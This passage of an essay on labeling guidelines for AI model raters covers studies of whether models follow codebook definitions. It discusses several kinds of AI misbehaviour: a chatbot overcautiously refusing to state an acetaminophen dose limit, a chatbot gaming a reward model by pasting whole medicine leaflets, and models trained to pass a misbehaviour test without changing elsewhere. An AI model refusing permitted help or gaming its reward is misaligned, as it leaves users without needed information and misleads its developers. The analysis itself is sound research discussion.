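| Qwen 3.5 9B, promises | 64% | 63% | 79% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, strategy in voting | 53% | 71% | 83% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, strategy in coordination games | 39% | 64% | 68% |

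Detail helped a great deal with strategic reasoning, a technical idea that was probably rare in the models' training data. It didn't help with promises, and Çelebi and Penczynski think this is because the models had already learned what a promise is. But the 21 examples raised GPT 5.4's score by 14 points, so the model apparently hadn't learned from its training or the written definitions exactly what these researchers counted as a promise.

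Beyond that point, 50 to 275 percent more explanation had no significant effect on GPT 5.4, and neither did the same amount of irrelevant text. Both affected small models, mainly when those models had no examples. More reasoning didn't make up for a missing definition. On the voting task, it lowered GPT 5.4's score by 11.5 points when the model had only the one-line instruction. The study used only messages on which two human coders agreed, so it left out the disputed cases where an extra rule might matter most.

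Models also have trouble with large numbers of categories. In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) tested small models on three political codebooks. The best weighted F1, an average over categories that gives common ones more weight, was 0.65 for US protests (8 categories), 0.57 for violence in Pakistan (12 categories) and 0.21 for a version of the manifesto codebook (142 categories). Halterman and Keith also read a sample of one model's answers for the manifestos and found that 45 percent broke the instructions, for example by naming several categories or inventing one.

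Dividing up the decision may help more than lengthening the codebook. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) had four small models code what one political actor did to another. (Zixian He, who led this work, is not the He who led the study in which experts explained cases that divided models.) The 15 categories require close reading. A prisoner's announcement of a hunger strike is coded as THREATEN, the strike itself as PROTEST, and the prisoner's ending it after negotiations as YIELD.

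| Guidance | Average F1 over the categories |
|---|---|
| Category names only | 0.457 |
| Names and short definitions | 0.574 |
| Definitions, examples and rules for difficult boundaries | 0.633 |
| An earlier system that checks hand-written statements and follows a decision tree | 0.824 |

The last row isn't a clean comparison, because researchers built that system specifically for this task. But its approach resembles that of Benoit and colleagues, who split one complicated choice into several simple ones for their workers.

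More detail can also make model raters agree more with one another without making them agree more with people. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying the scoring instructions had this effect. The paper also cites a study in which examples, added context and a separate judgment for each criterion tended to help, while more complex instructions hurt.

### Whether models follow the definitions

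A model that labels a riot correctly may be using the codebook's definition of RIOT or only the word's ordinary meaning. Both lead to the same answer, so measuring accuracy doesn't show which one the model used. Halterman and Keith therefore designed tests to distinguish them.

In one test, they added a note to the codebook that a category doesn't apply if the document discusses an elephant, and added a sentence about elephants to the documents. A developer could do the same with a model rater. Suppose a chatbot refuses to say how much acetaminophen an adult can take, and the developer adds a temporary rule that OVERCAUTION doesn't apply if the user mentions a bicycle:

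| Bicycle rule in the guidelines | User mentions a bicycle | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | OVERCAUTION |
| No | Yes | OVERCAUTION |
| Yes | No | OVERCAUTION |
| Yes | Yes | Not OVERCAUTION |

A rater that ignores the rule gets three of the four right, so it should pass only if it gets all four. Both models that Halterman and Keith tested this way did poorly.

Other results were similar. On the Pakistan codebook, one model's score fell from 0.29 to 0.20 when it was given one-sentence definitions as well as the category names. It put a manifesto statement about education funding under welfare, although the codebook excludes education from that category. It also coded a demonstration as a rally, apparently because the first sentence contained the word "rally".

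He and colleagues found that reversing the order of the entries in the fullest codebook changed 21.2 percent of the models' answers, although the names and definitions stayed the same. Accuracy hardly changed (0.619 before and 0.625 after), so a developer that checked only accuracy would have missed these changes.

#### Swapping the names

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, went further and attached every definition to the wrong name. A model that follows the text should then use RALLY, say, for whatever the codebook now defines as a rally. They tried ten such rearrangements on 1,000 documents from each of the three political codebooks. Mistral-7B, a small model, gave these answers:

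| Codebook | Followed the new definitions | Kept the original meanings | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | 11% | 56% | 33% |
| Violence in Pakistan | 13% | 21% | 66% |
| Manifestos | 3% | 30% | 67% |

This is strong evidence that names matter, but weaker evidence that models would ignore a realistic definition. People would also make mistakes if "riot" meant assassination, and none of these studies tested people on the swapped codebooks. For two of the codebooks, most answers fit neither the original nor the swapped definitions, which looks more like confusion than reliance on the old meanings.

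Models can use definitions when the label names have no familiar meaning. He and colleagues replaced the label names with neutral ones such as LABEL_1. Models given definitions still scored between 0.52 and 0.63, while models given only labeled examples scored 0.15.

#### Borrowing a definition

Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, ran a more realistic test. They had nine models look for toxic or hateful content in five datasets that define it differently, and sometimes gave a model the definition from another dataset. With narrow definitions, such as one that required an attack on a group's identity, the models flagged too little, by 7 to 12 percentage points. With broad ones, they flagged too much, by 9 to 13 points. The definitions therefore did affect how the models labeled. But the models reported about the same confidence with any definition,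 85 to 91 percent, so a developer can't use a model's confidence to detect a wrong definition in its guidelines.

When a model mislabeled a text with only the name of the task to go on, adding definitions or examples corrected the mistake only 34.8 percent of the time. The rate was 52 percent for mistakes made with moderate confidence and 21 percent for those made with the highest confidence. Some of these may not have been mistakes, because Casanova and colleagues counted any difference from the dataset's label as an error, and the labels don't always fit the dataset's own definition. One borrowed definition produced slightly higher accuracy than the correct ones, at 82.6 percent against 82.0.

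They also found a simple way to compare models before labeling anything. They asked each model what makes content toxic and measured how similar its answer was to a dataset's definition. Models whose answers were closer to the definition tended to be more accurate on that dataset, with a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between datasets.

The models in these four studies are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so their failure rates probably overstate the problem for today's best model raters. The newer models that Nakamura and colleagues tested did well on a different test, which measured agreement with the students. On tasks where the students agreed relatively well with each other, with an average alpha of 0.61, all but the oldest model reached an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. But a model can agree with people because it shares their ordinary understanding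 of a word.

### Why model raters need the text but may not obey it

A trained team learns much of its codebook in conversation. Tai and Li point out that a model without examples has to rely much more on what the codebook says. The model also lacks an expert's outside knowledge of the subject unless its training covered it. Benoit, De Marchi and Laver (2026), in *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding*, found that models' scores differed from experts' on topics like decentralization, where manifestos avoid stating unpopular positions but experts could draw on other knowledge of the parties.

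A model also has its own idea of what "toxic" or "overcautious" means, learned in training. It can rely on that idea where the guidelines have a gap, and may follow it even where the guidelines contradict it. People have such ideas too, but their colleagues notice when they keep using a word in their own way.

A developer should therefore test rules most carefully where they depart from ordinary language. Many people would call an answer with four sentences of disclaimers overcautious, but under the OVERCAUTION entry it should only be labeled WORDY. The developer could have a model rater label such answers twice, once with the real code names and once with neutral ones. If many labels change, the name is affecting them, and a less suggestive one might help.

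Training a rater on human labels can raise its score without making it follow the written definitions more closely. Halterman and Keith raised a model's score on the Pakistan codebook from 0.53 to 0.82 this way. Mishra and colleagues trained two models on each of the three codebooks and then swapped the category names. All six trained versions kept to the original meanings more often than before training, by 5 to 29 points, and only one followed the new definitions more often, by 2 points. A rater trained on last year's labels may therefore keep applying last year's guidelines after the developer has changed them. Mishra and colleagues only tested swapped names, though, and a trained rater might adopt a small change to a boundary more easily.

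Models can also follow the examples instead of the codebook's text. When Mishra and colleagues added labeled examples similar to each document, accuracy rose considerably on two of the three codebooks. But copying the most common label among those examples, without using a language model, produced 74 to 93 percent of the improvement. The models followed the swapped definitions much more often when the examples matched them. A developer that revises a rule should update its examples at the same time.

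### Explained reasons or detailed rules

Some developers doubt that an AI system should learn its behavior from detailed rules. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways. It keeps firm rules for a few especially high-stakes matters, including a rule against ever helping with a bioweapons attack.

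One reason is that nobody can foresee every case, so following a rule will sometimes produce the wrong answer. A deeper worry is that a model may learn the wrong lesson from following the rule in those cases. The constitution's example is a rule to always recommend professional help when someone brings up an emotional topic. If Claude had to do this even when it didn't serve the person, Claude might come to see itself as something that cares more about protecting itself than about the person. In the case of the tired user, a rule that referral always comes first would end the labelers' disagreement, but it could similarly teach a chatbot to send people away.

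Anthropic also has experimental evidence for teaching models reasons. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehavior then fell to about zero on a test that placed them in fictional dilemmas, a situation quite different from giving advice. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

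This is good evidence that narrow examples can teach a model to pass a test without changing how it behaves elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about codebooks, because the alternative was similar cases, not detailed rules. The training materials also differed in ways other than whether they gave reasons. And a codebook entry can include its reason. The entry for OVERCAUTION, for example, could say that a person who doesn't get the dose limit from the chatbot may guess it.

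#### Teaching and measuring

A defender of detailed rules can reply that teaching and measuring are different jobs. A driving instructor tries to develop judgment because no list covers everything that happens on the road, but an examiner works from a list of faults so that a learner's result doesn't depend on who the examiner is. Similarly, a constitution has to prepare a model for situations nobody has thought of, while labeling guidelines have to get different people to judge existing answers the same way. OpenAI's tests of its Model Spec fit this view, since the grading model was more accurate when given a short note on what would count as compliance in each case.

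The reply works well when the labels are used only for evaluation, but it is weaker when they are used for training, because the chatbot then learns to score well on the listed codes. For example, a chatbot trained on the OVERCAUTION entry and its order of priority could answer every question about a medicine by pasting in the whole package leaflet. The answer would contain the right figure and all the warnings, so its only fault would be WORDY, the mildest of the four. It would lose to a good short answer but beat any answer that missed a warning.

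If 2 percent of a chatbot's answers are pasted leaflets, they can change an evaluation by at most 2 points. Training can have a much larger effect. Suppose the reward model scores pasted leaflets half a point higher than other answers on average, and the penalty for straying from the original behavior has a weight of 0.1, as in the tired user example. At the mathematical optimum, which real training only approaches, the odds of a pasted leaflet are multiplied by e^(0.5/0.1), or about 148, which raises the share of pasted leaflets from 2 percent to 75 percent.

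Vague guidelines can have the same problem, because labelers who judge by intuition may favor long answers, and training can exaggerate that preference just as much. If the rule is written down, the developer can at least find the sentence that favors leaflet-like answers and change it.

Labelers may read a careful explanation of why unnecessary caution is harmful, but the reward model is trained only on which answer they chose. A developer that wants its chatbot to learn the reason has to include it in training some other way, as Anthropic does with documents about the constitution. Anthropic also uses the constitution to rank Claude's answers, so the constitution itself needs some of the exact wording that could otherwise be left to separate labeling guidelines.

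The developer can preserve some of the separation by keeping a few measurements out of training. It could ask a sample of users whether they found the dose limit and how long it took. If OVERCAUTION becomes rarer while users take longer to find the limit, the chatbot is probably learning the wording of the rule and missing its purpose.
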